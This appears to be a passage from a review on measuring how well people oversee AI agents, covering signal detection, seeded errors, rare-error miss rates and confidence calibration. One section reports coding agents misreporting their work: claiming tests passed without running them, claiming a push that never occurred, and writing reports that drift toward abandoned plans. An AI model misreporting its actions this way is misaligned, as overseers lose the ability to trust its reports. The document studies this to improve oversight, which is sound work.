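Asking people how well they understand something is much easier than testing them, but their answers can be badly wrong. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) named one such error the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale and used it to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism,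 and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures.

Users may misinterpret a question about how well they understand an agent. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean "How do I use it?", and people may answer the easier question. A user who says she understands an agent may only mean that she knows which buttons to press. If her rating falls after she tries to explain the agent, that is also an imperfect sign that she has found a particular gap in her knowledge. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers et al. (2023) found that explaining something unrelated also lowers people's ratings of their understanding.

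Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted the procedure to AI explanations. Participants played private lenders who saw loan requests along with an AI's estimate of the risk of default. Coloured cells showed how far each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 online. The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 before they saw any explanations and 4.75 afterwards. The moderated group, who saw the explanations from the start, rated theirs at 4.60.

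Participants then wrote down how they thought the AI worked and took an eight-question test. In six questions, they predicted which of five ranges the AI's estimate for a new request would fall in. In the other two, they picked which of three requests had the highest or lowest estimated risk. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, while guessing would have given 1.86. Taking the test did not significantly lower people's ratings in either group, but seeing their results did, to 3.73 in the moderated group and 3.64 online.

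The online group therefore ended with a lower rating than it gave before seeing any explanations. If the researchers had asked only once, straight after the explanations, they would have reported an improvement. The study doesn't show whether the explanations improved test scores, because nobody took the test without the explanations.

Self-ratings can also fall while understanding improves. *Better Together* (2024), a study of novices who discussed uses of AI, found that explanations improved participants' understanding but lowered their ratings of it. The explanations may have shown them how much more there was to know. A researcher who had only the ratings would have concluded that the explanations reduced understanding.

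### When the trace is wrong

A trace is unfaithful when it misdescribes what the agent did. A user can read such a trace correctly and still be wrong about the agent's actions. One log listed more groceries than the cart held, and the participants who believed it would have received full marks if researchers had taken the answer key from the log.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. They compared the agents' plans and final reports with a log of the agents' actions, which is recorded by the surrounding software rather than the agent. A typical session had 59 actions and ended with a report that made four claims. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the mix of actions from the report alone, it scored about 0.20 on a scale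 where 1 is a perfect match.

Both figures partly reflect how short the reports are. A true report can leave out most of the work, and the method counts each claim as at most one action, so "I updated the tests" counts as one even if it took ten edits.

The log did not support some of the reports. In one, the agent claimed that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, it said it had sent its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no such action. The language model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used as a judge found no support for 35.3% of the claims. When they checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 56%, mostly because the model had marked unsupported claims as supported. They therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3% and can't say how common unsupported claims are.

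Plans aren't a reliable source for an answer key either, because agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average. These departures weren't necessarily mistakes, since developers were no more likely to change the agent's code afterwards when it had strayed further from its plan.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that reports drifted towards the plan when the agent had departed from it. They scored each report as

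(overlap with the plan − overlap with the log) / length of the report,

where the overlap is the longest series of action types, such as reading or writing a file, that both contain in the same order. Part of the drift follows from the formula. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so the score can't be above zero. Only a departure from the plan makes a positive score possible. The sessions with the largest departures are better evidence, because many of their reports did match the abandoned plan more closely than the actions.

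The answer key for questions about what the agent did has to come from the environment in which it acted, such as the shop's order records, the contents of the cart or the test output. An action log is better than the agent's own report, but it may show only that the agent sent a cancellation, not that the shop accepted it. For questions about what the agent would do, researchers have to run it. They can still take answers from the trace to test whether people can read it, as long as they report that score separately.

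If participants can see only the agent's trace, and it doesn't contain enough information to answer a question, "I can't tell" should count as correct. Suppose a shopper reads "Duplicate order cancelled" and is asked which order the agent cancelled. If she answers that she can't tell, she understands her situation better than a shopper who names an order.

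## How is the quality of oversight measured?

A person who can say exactly what an agent did may still accept work that she should reject. To measure oversight quality, researchers therefore ask people to accept or reject an agent's work and count how often they are right. The researchers need to know beforehand which work is wrong, which is hard in ordinary runs because some results are only partly right. Seeding the work with errors avoids most of this problem, because the researchers know where they put them.

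### Why a test needs correct work as well

A researcher could turn the lamp case into a test by preparing two versions of the same run. In one version the agent cancels order 4423, as the shopper wanted, and in the other it cancels 4417. Everything else stays the same, so only the error can explain a difference in the verdicts. Each person sees one version of this run, mixed in random order with other runs, some correct and some wrong.

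The correct runs are needed to show whether participants can tell good work from bad, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models, not people, as overseers of recommendations such as a French restaurant for a diner on a budget. Each recommendation had a correct version and a version that broke one of the user's requirements, and the customer reviews on display always exposed the error. Taken together, the models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations, however detailed the accompanying trace was. One model, which would have scored nearly full marks on a test containing only errors, also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and this rose to 96% as the trace became more detailed.

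Chen and colleagues also recorded the models' reasons, and in 98% of the catches the model named the requirement that the recommendation had broken. Studies with people need to record reasons too. A shopper might reject the wrong cancellation because the agent took too long, and a researcher who looked only at the verdict would count that as a catch.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, count unfair outputs as errors alongside inaccurate ones, and note that anyone studying unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. Agents raise similar problems. If a user asks for the cheapest flight and the agent books one that costs £3 more but saves a five-hour stopover, some people will reasonably accept it. Researchers can leave such cases out or tell participants which standard to apply.

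The score also depends on whether the researcher scores each action or the whole run. Suppose that one of an agent's 40 actions is wrong, and a participant flags that action and three sound ones. The participant has caught the error but raised false alarms on 8% of the sound actions (3 of 39). If the researcher scores only the whole run, the participant is recorded as rejecting a bad run, and the false alarms aren't counted.

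### Sensitivity and the criterion

Langer and colleagues propose analysing reviewers' verdicts with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, such as whether a faint tone was present. In this theory, every output seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but some correct outputs seem more suspicious than some wrong ones. The reviewer sets a threshold of suspicion and rejects every output above it.

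The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong outputs that she rejects. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. Researchers combine them into two measures:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is how far apart wrong and correct outputs seem to the reviewer, and is 0 when she can't tell them apart. The criterion, *c*, is the position of her threshold for rejecting an output, relative to the midpoint between the two groups. It is positive when she needs a lot of evidence to reject an output and negative when she rejects readily.

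Suppose that people check 10 wrong and 10 correct outputs with each of two invented interfaces:

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53 | 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.51 | −0.29 |

B's users catch more errors than A's because they reject more outputs of both kinds, but they are worse at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. A designer who counted only the errors caught would miss this and choose B. If A's users kept their sensitivity but rejected 4 of the 10 correct outputs, the theory predicts they would catch 9 of the 10 errors, one more than B's users.

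Twenty outputs are too few to establish a difference of this size. If one person had produced each column, the difference in *d′* would be 0.44 with a standard error of about 0.9, so chance could easily explain it. Small tests also produce perfect scores, for which *z* is infinite. Researchers usually correct for this by adding half a case to the rejections and one case to the total, so 10 catches out of 10 count as 10.5 out of 11. The formulas also assume that suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for wrong and correct outputs, which may not be true of a particular set of errors.

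An interface can shift the criterion without changing accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some used tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations had a criterion between 0.19 and 0.34 lower than people who worked alone, meaning they needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Task knowledge predicted higher sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion.

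Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this shift, which matters when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, as in judging whether a suspect is guilty. Benk and Miller's participants were judging the puzzle, not the AI's work, so the study doesn't show whether an agent's trace would make people more or less ready to reject what the agent has done.

### When errors are rare

In the invented test, half of the outputs were wrong. Suppose instead that only 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that users' hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. A's users then catch 30 errors and raise 95 false alarms, while B's users catch 40 errors and raise 380 false alarms. About one in four rejections by A's users is justified, compared with fewer than one in ten by B's users. For each additional error they catch, B's users raise more than 28 additional false alarms, compared with 1.5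 in the balanced test.

The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of oversight quality here, because someone who accepted all 1,000 outputs without checking them would score 95%, compared with 88.5% with A and 61% with B.

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the standard calculation from signal detection theory. In terms of the criterion *c*, and with *p* for the share of outputs that are wrong, it comes to

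best *c* = (1 / *d′*) × ln[((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)].

If 5% of outputs are wrong and a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion for A's users is about 1.9. They would then catch only about 6 of the 50 errors and raise about 3 false alarms. If a missed error is 19 times as bad, the best criterion is 0. A person who misses most of the rare errors may therefore be attentive and trying to be right as often as possible.

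In practice, hit rates probably fall when errors become rare. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of searches or fewer.

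Researchers give different explanations for why people miss rare targets. People may come to expect nothing and raise their threshold for reporting a target, which should also reduce false alarms. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but their false alarms didn't change with the target rate. There were only a few false alarms per session, so a small change would have been hard to see. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses to inattention, based on 60 people searching for targets that were present in either 10% or 50% of trials. The cause matters to designers because telling people to be more suspicious can lower a threshold that is too high, but may only add false alarms if they have stopped looking.

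These people were searching pictures, not reading an agent's trace. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* also notes that people in older vigilance research watched for signals that soon vanished, while a radiologist's image stays in view until the radiologist moves on. A finished trace is more like the radiologist's image, and a live view of the agent's browser is more like the vanishing signal.

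Studies of AI advice have had similar results to the visual searches. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports that people find a machine-learning model's errors harder to detect when they are rare. In one experiment, the model was right only half the time, and participants who noticed fewer of its errors overestimated its accuracy. A reviewer who misses errors may therefore check less and miss even more. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked with a diagnostic system that became less reliable over four blocks of cases. Afterwards, six reported noticing the decline, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system.

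A laboratory test in which half of the outputs are wrong is likely to overstate the share of errors people catch in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. But a test with a realistic error rate takes much longer. If 5% of outputs are wrong, each participant has to check about 200 outputs to encounter 10 errors, which would take nearly 27 hours with programming tasks of about eight minutes each. Researchers can instead give each of many participants a long series with one or two errors, or run two versions of the study with different error rates and measure how much the share of errors people catch falls when errors are rarer.

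An organisation can also seed errors into people's everyday work to keep them alert. The evidence from visual search is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve the detection of rare targets. Only one worked, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

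### Programmers and silent defects

In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, each participant completed six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, a silent defect for another and a visible failure for the third. A silent defect was wrong code that passed the automatic checks, while a visible failure was wrong code that failed them and included a comment exposing the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

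In the billing task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal the error, and even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would miss it. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the code would return the full charge instead of zero.

This is why so many silent defects survived even though participants had checked something. In 23 of the 71 cases, their only check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

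The overall repair rate of 39% is an average over six very different defects:

| Task | Seeded defect | Repaired | Mean confidence (1–5) | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.67 |
| Attendance | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.30 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first status reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.92 |
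| Waitlist | Keeps the request listed first, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.40 |
| Tags | Keeps duplicates that differ only in capital letters | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.11 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.14 |

The repair rate runs from 8% to 75%, depending on the defect. The same programmers might have looked competent if the study had used six defects like the one in the billing task, and would have looked helpless with six like the one in the conflicts task. Neither figure measures how often programmers catch the errors that coding agents make in daily work, because Dissanayake and colleagues chose the defects. Researchers who compare two interfaces should use the same defects with both, and enough of them that one easy or hard case can't decide the result.

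Participants who rated themselves as beginners in Python repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with repairing more defects.

Participants were nearly as confident when they had missed the defect as when they had repaired it. They rated how sure they were that their final solution met all the requirements, and in 34 of the 43 cases in which the defect remained (79%), they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, mean confidence was 4.30 when they had repaired the defect and 4.12 when they had not. In the second, it was 4.22 and 3.94. Seeing their results between rounds hardly changed this pattern. To measure calibration, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy across all verdicts, researchers would also need the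 ratings for correct code.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. Participants rated their own checking at 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Among the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, the rating was 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. But participants gave these ratings after finishing the task, and finding a defect may itself make people feel they were thorough.

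Participants repaired more silent defects in the second round than in the first, although they went beyond the compulsory check about as often. They produced evidence that revealed the defect in 20 cases, up from 15, and recognised the defect in 19, up from 11. Dissanayake and colleagues take this as a sign that participants targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better.

Another possible explanation is that feedback after the first round made participants readier to reject solutions. Many learned from it that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. One participant concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Those who had discovered this had good reason to reject more, because two thirds of the agent's solutions contained a defect, far more than most people would expect at work.

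Dissanayake and colleagues don't report the false-alarm rate, which would help to separate better judgement from greater suspicion. Participants handed in 72 tasks in which the agent's code was correct, but neither the main text nor the appendices give the number of times they "repaired" it anyway. If their sensitivity (d′) was 1 in both rounds, the rise in repairs from 28% to 51% would imply that false alarms had tripled, from about 6% to 17%. If false alarms had stayed at 6%, sensitivity would have risen from 1 to about 1.6. The published figures are compatible with either account.

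The study also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards, and overall it didn't. Participants repaired 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison is weak because by the second round everyone had already encountered a visible failure in the first.

Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This fits the idea that a failure makes people more alert until the next success, but the 11 cases come from only six people, all of whom had the tasks in the same order. The counts are also inconsistent with the paper's figure of 40% for the same 35 cases, which corresponds to 14 repairs rather than 13. If the missing repair belongs to the smaller group, the comparison becomes 12 of 24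 against 2 of 11, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.14. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

### Clicks, approvals and minutes

Seeding errors takes a lot of work, whereas software can automatically record clicks, approvals and time spent. These records show what people did, but are easy to mistake for a measure of how well people oversaw the agent.

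Approval rates are the least informative measure of oversight quality. If 50 of 1,000 outputs contain errors, a perfect reviewer approves 950. A reviewer who rejects 50 at random also approves 950, but catches only two or three of the errors on average. A fall in the approval rate could mean that reviewers have started to find mistakes, that they have become more suspicious of everything, or that the agent has got worse.

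Counts of checks have a similar weakness. Between the two rounds of the Python study, the programmers nearly doubled the share of silent defects they repaired, but a count of their additional checks would have barely changed. Some had handed the checking back to the agent. One asked it to write tests and then ran them, which is useful only if the person knows what the tests leave out. Typing speed, the number of deletions and cursor travel distance also did not distinguish the defects that participants repaired from those they missed.

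Participants spent 62% of their time without typing when they repaired the defect, compared with 43% when they did not. They may have been reading or thinking, but they would have scored lower on engagement if it had been measured by typing and clicking.

Time is more closely related to success, but it is still a poor substitute for measuring it. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they repaired the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. Across tasks, more time did not mean more repairs. Participants spent the least time on the billing task and repaired the most defects there, while they spent nearly nine minutes on the conflicts task and all but one of them missed the defect. Requiring a minimum reading time would not have helped them work out which test to run.

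Dissanayake and colleagues also had participants wear smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured heart activity and breathing. People's eyes came to rest fewer times per minute in tasks where they repaired the defect than in tasks where they missed it (147 against 167). This difference probably reflected who was good at the task, because the pattern reversed among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other. Heart activity and breathing did not differ reliably between repaired and missed defects. They changed mainly over the session, as people settled in.

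*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, compares two ways for regulators to check human oversight. Checklists are simple but may not work, while tests of real overseers take a lot of resources. On a checklist, a company can truthfully tick a box that says a person reviews every output, even if that person approves them all without reading them.

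Activity records are useful for finding where oversight fails. But to judge whether a check was relevant, the researchers in the Python study had to know where each defect was and read participants' messages and tests one by one.

### What checking costs

Activity also matters as a cost. An interface that helps people catch every error is no use if checking takes longer than doing the work by hand. One way to include this is to express everything in minutes:

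total cost = checking time + time spent on rejected outputs + (missed errors × cost of a missed error)

Suppose that checking each of the 1,000 outputs takes one minute with A and half a minute with B, and that every rejection, justified or not, takes five minutes to sort out. A's users spend 1,000 minutes checking and 625 on their 125 rejections. B's users spend 500 minutes checking and 2,100 on their 420 rejections. Users miss 20 errors with A and 10 with B, while not checking at all leaves 50. If each missed error wastes less than about 54 minutes, not checking takes the least time overall. Between 54 and about 97 minutes, A is the better interface, and above that B is better, despite its lower sensitivity.

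Studies rarely provide all these figures, but they can report the parts. They should report time spent on correct outputs separately, because if most of an agent's outputs are correct, most of the checking time will go into confirming them. They should also report time alongside accuracy. Benk and Miller's participants took 28.9 seconds per puzzle with only a recommendation and 48.5 seconds when they explored the evidence without one. Accuracy did not differ significantly, so the recommendation looks more efficient, unless the mistakes it encourages are the more harmful ones.

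The amount of human review needed depends on the agent as well as the interface. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one system needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. An interface tested with only one agent may therefore save more or less work with another.

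The time spent checking doesn't show how tiring it is. Researchers often measure this with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, effort, frustration and other aspects of workload. Dissanayake and colleagues had participants complete it after every task but report no results from it in the main text. A high workload may be acceptable for six short tasks but could lower the hit rate over a full day, so researchers who expect people to use an interface for hours should place some of the seeded errors near the end of a long session.

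## What does a user's confidence reveal?

Checking would take less effort if people knew which of their verdicts were doubtful, because they could recheck only those. Confidence ratings can show whether people do know. But designers who claim that an interface "improves confidence" may mean any of three beliefs, and a rise in any of them can do harm.

| Belief | Question in the lamp case | When a higher rating does harm |
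|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own verdict | "How sure are you that you were right to accept this cancellation?" | The verdict is wrong, and she sees no reason to look again |
| Trust in the agent | "How likely is the agent to cancel the right order next time?" | The agent is less reliable than she thinks, and she stops checking |
| Confidence in one's ability to supervise | "If the agent cancelled the wrong order, would you notice?" | She gives the agent tasks whose errors she can't detect |

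Users' confidence in their own verdicts and their trust in the agent can move in opposite directions. An interface that exposes more of an agent's mistakes may make users more confident in their verdicts but should lower their trust in the agent, so a designer who measured only trust would think the interface had failed.

People can come to trust a system quickly. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system for reviewing scientific literature, and 22 of them said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. Those who expected to save more time were somewhat more willing to do so. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to oversee an agent less as they grew more confident in it, which is reasonable if the agent has proved reliable. Confidence ratings don't always predict behaviour, though. *Metacognition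 and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured people's confidence in themselves and in the AI separately. Neither was related to whether people verified the AI's output, judged by whether they added information it had left out. Few people verified the output, so a weak relationship would have been hard to detect.

Researchers can measure people's confidence in their ability to supervise by asking what share of their verdicts they expect to be right. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), people sorted videos into AI-made and human-made ones. On average, they estimated their accuracy at 61.9%, and it was 62.5%. These averages were close because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Individual estimates ranged from 11% to 100%.

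*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) found that on one problem, participants' confidence in their ability to verify a solution was 80.0%, but their accuracy was 47.8%. This is indirect evidence, because solving a problem and checking a solution are different skills. Participants in a pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), showed some awareness of their limits. They rated their ability to prove a solution correct lower as the problems became more complex.

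In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) point out that a single overall rating also can't show why someone rates herself too highly. She may be unable to tell her good verdicts from her bad ones, or she may dislike giving herself low marks. Researchers need a rating for each verdict to separate these two explanations.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose the shopper has judged ten cancellations and was right about seven. After each verdict, before she learns the answer, she states the probability that her verdict is right. She is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often she is right, so that, for example, 80% of the verdicts she gives an 80% probability are right. She discriminates well if she is more confident in her right verdicts than in her wrong ones.

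A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the user gave a higher confidence rating to a randomly chosen right verdict than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that the user's confidence is no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

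The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination:

Brier score = average of (*f* − *c*)²,

where *f* is the stated probability and *c* is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Fleming and Lau describe how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + calibration error − resolution.

Here *p* is the overall share of verdicts that were right, 0.7 in this case, so the first part is 0.21. The calibration error is the squared gap between each confidence level and the share of verdicts that were right at that level, averaged over all verdicts. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share right at each level and the overall share, so it is large when success rates differ greatly between confidence levels.

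Here are four ways in which the shopper might have rated the same ten verdicts:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for five verdicts (four right), 60% for the other five (three right) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% for the seven right ones, 80% for the three wrong ones | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
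| 95% for all ten | 0.06 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

In the second row she is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't indicate which verdicts to recheck. She is badly overconfident in the third row, yet anyone who knew her habits could find all three mistakes by rechecking every verdict she gave at 80%. The first and third rows have almost the same Brier score for different reasons, so a study should report the components of the score as well as the total.

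The last row shows how an interface could "improve confidence" and do only harm. If the shopper's ratings change from those in the first row to those in the last, her average confidence rises from 70% to 95%, but her verdicts stay the same and she loses the little information she had about which verdicts were doubtful.

Ten verdicts are enough to illustrate the measures but far too few to establish anyone's calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated person would get all five of her 80% verdicts right about a third of the time. Discrimination also tends to rise when the task gets easier, as Fleming and Lau note, so two interfaces are easiest to compare when people are about equally accurate with both.

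### What a seven-point scale leaves out

Many studies ask for confidence on a scale from 1 to 7. Such a scale can show discrimination, which only requires higher ratings to go with right verdicts, but not calibration, because nobody has said what share of verdicts should be right at a rating of 5. Fleming and Lau note that a rating of "4" means little outside the experiment, whereas researchers can check a probability of 0.7 against what happened.

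Researchers can convert the ratings into percentages, but the result then depends on the conversion. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people judged whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. They were right about 30% of the time when they rated their confidence at 2 and 82% of the time at 7, which is clear evidence of discrimination. The paper also reports a calibration error of 0.20. If 1 stands for 0% and 7 for 100%, a rating of 2 means 17%, and people who gave it were underconfident. But someone guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, so 1 might equally stand for 50%. A rating of 2 would then mean 58%, and the same people would be overconfident.

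Pooling everyone's confidence ratings can also mislead. An early observation quoted in *Reverse engineering of metacognition* is that some people are nearly always confident and others seldom are. A group of confident experts and unconfident beginners will therefore appear to distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones well, even if no individual does. It is safer to compare each person's ratings on right verdicts with their ratings on wrong ones.

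### Confidence in AI answers

Most research on calibration in people who check AI output concerns single answers, and most of it finds that people are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read language models' answers to test questions, along with explanations, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, these estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, did much better (AUC about 0.75 to 0.78).

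Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC for this discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People did respond sensibly to such phrases. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, calibration and discrimination improved.

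Participants in that study were mostly overconfident about the multiple-choice answers, but this result depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Someone used to a more reliable model would look overconfident on such a set even if her expectations were right for everyday use. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are also old now. The choice of questions is less of a problem for the finding on length, because the same questions appeared with explanations of different lengths.

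Later studies found mixed effects of explanations on confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), mean confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when people saw an explanation as well as the AI's prediction, but accuracy did not improve further. In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations had no effect on confidence. Participants were slightly more confident when the AI's advice was right, by at most about 0.2 points out of 7.

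Users can also stay confident while getting worse at spotting errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people verify AI answers against a source document. With explanations written by a language model, people worked faster than with the document alone and remained confident, but they relied more on the AI's answers and were worse at spotting the wrong ones.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used the Brier score to compare two kinds of AI help. People judged factual claims before and after either a debate between two AIs or a conversation with a single AI adviser. The debate improved their score from 0.272 to 0.231, while the adviser worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

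One reason may be that people pick up the AI's apparent certainty. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. An overconfident person became better calibrated when the AI displayed less confidence than she had, and worse calibrated when it displayed more. An agent's interface can display certainty without a number, for example with a green check mark beside a claim.

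### The controlled Magentic-UI study

The final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface with such check marks. Twelve employees of a large technology firm, all with some experience of agents, each judged eight finished runs, four with a copy of Magentic-UI's ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Two of the four answers in each set were wrong. The GPT-5 agent had answered research questions that nobody could verify from a single screenshot. Participants could use a web browser freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per run.

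Both displays showed the agent's text, screenshots and final answer. The new display added a hand-written list of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a red X meant the evidence contradicted this, and a yellow question mark meant it was unknown. Clicking an item took the user to the relevant text or screenshot. A green check mark could be wrong because the lists were based on the agent's account. For each run, participants answered "Is this result correct?" with yes or no, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and gave their reasons.

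The paper reports percentages and averages. The counts in this table are arithmetic based on those figures:

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when rejecting a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
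| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when rejecting a correct answer | 1.50 | – |

The paper lists no rejections of correct answers with the new display, so participants must have accepted all 24. The other 13 of their 37 right verdicts were therefore errors they caught. With the ordinary trace, the mean confidence of 1.50 and standard deviation of 0.71 fit two mistaken rejections, rated 1 and 2. These counts also reproduce the paper's overall averages for confidence and time.

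In the recount, participants caught no more errors with the new display. The whole gain in accuracy (Hedges' *g* 0.18) came from two fewer mistaken rejections, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.49 by Fisher's exact test). Participants caught errors faster with the new display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. The effect size was −0.65, but its interval ran from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a slight delay.

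The most worrying result is that participants' confidence in the verdicts where they missed an error rose from 3.64 to 4.82 (effect size 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich write in their summary that the interface improved participants' confidence more than their accuracy, but becoming more confident in a wrong verdict is not an improvement.

### Does the result hold up?

Comparing people's confidence only on the errors they missed can mislead, because the interface may affect which errors they miss. Suppose that with an old display people miss four errors and rate their confidence at 2, 3, 5 and 6, an average of 4. A new display helps them catch the two errors they were unsure about. The average for the remaining misses is now 5.5, although nobody has become more confident. In the Magentic-UI study, participants missed 11 errors with each display, so a drop in the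 number of misses can't explain the result. But they may have missed different errors, or different people may have missed them.

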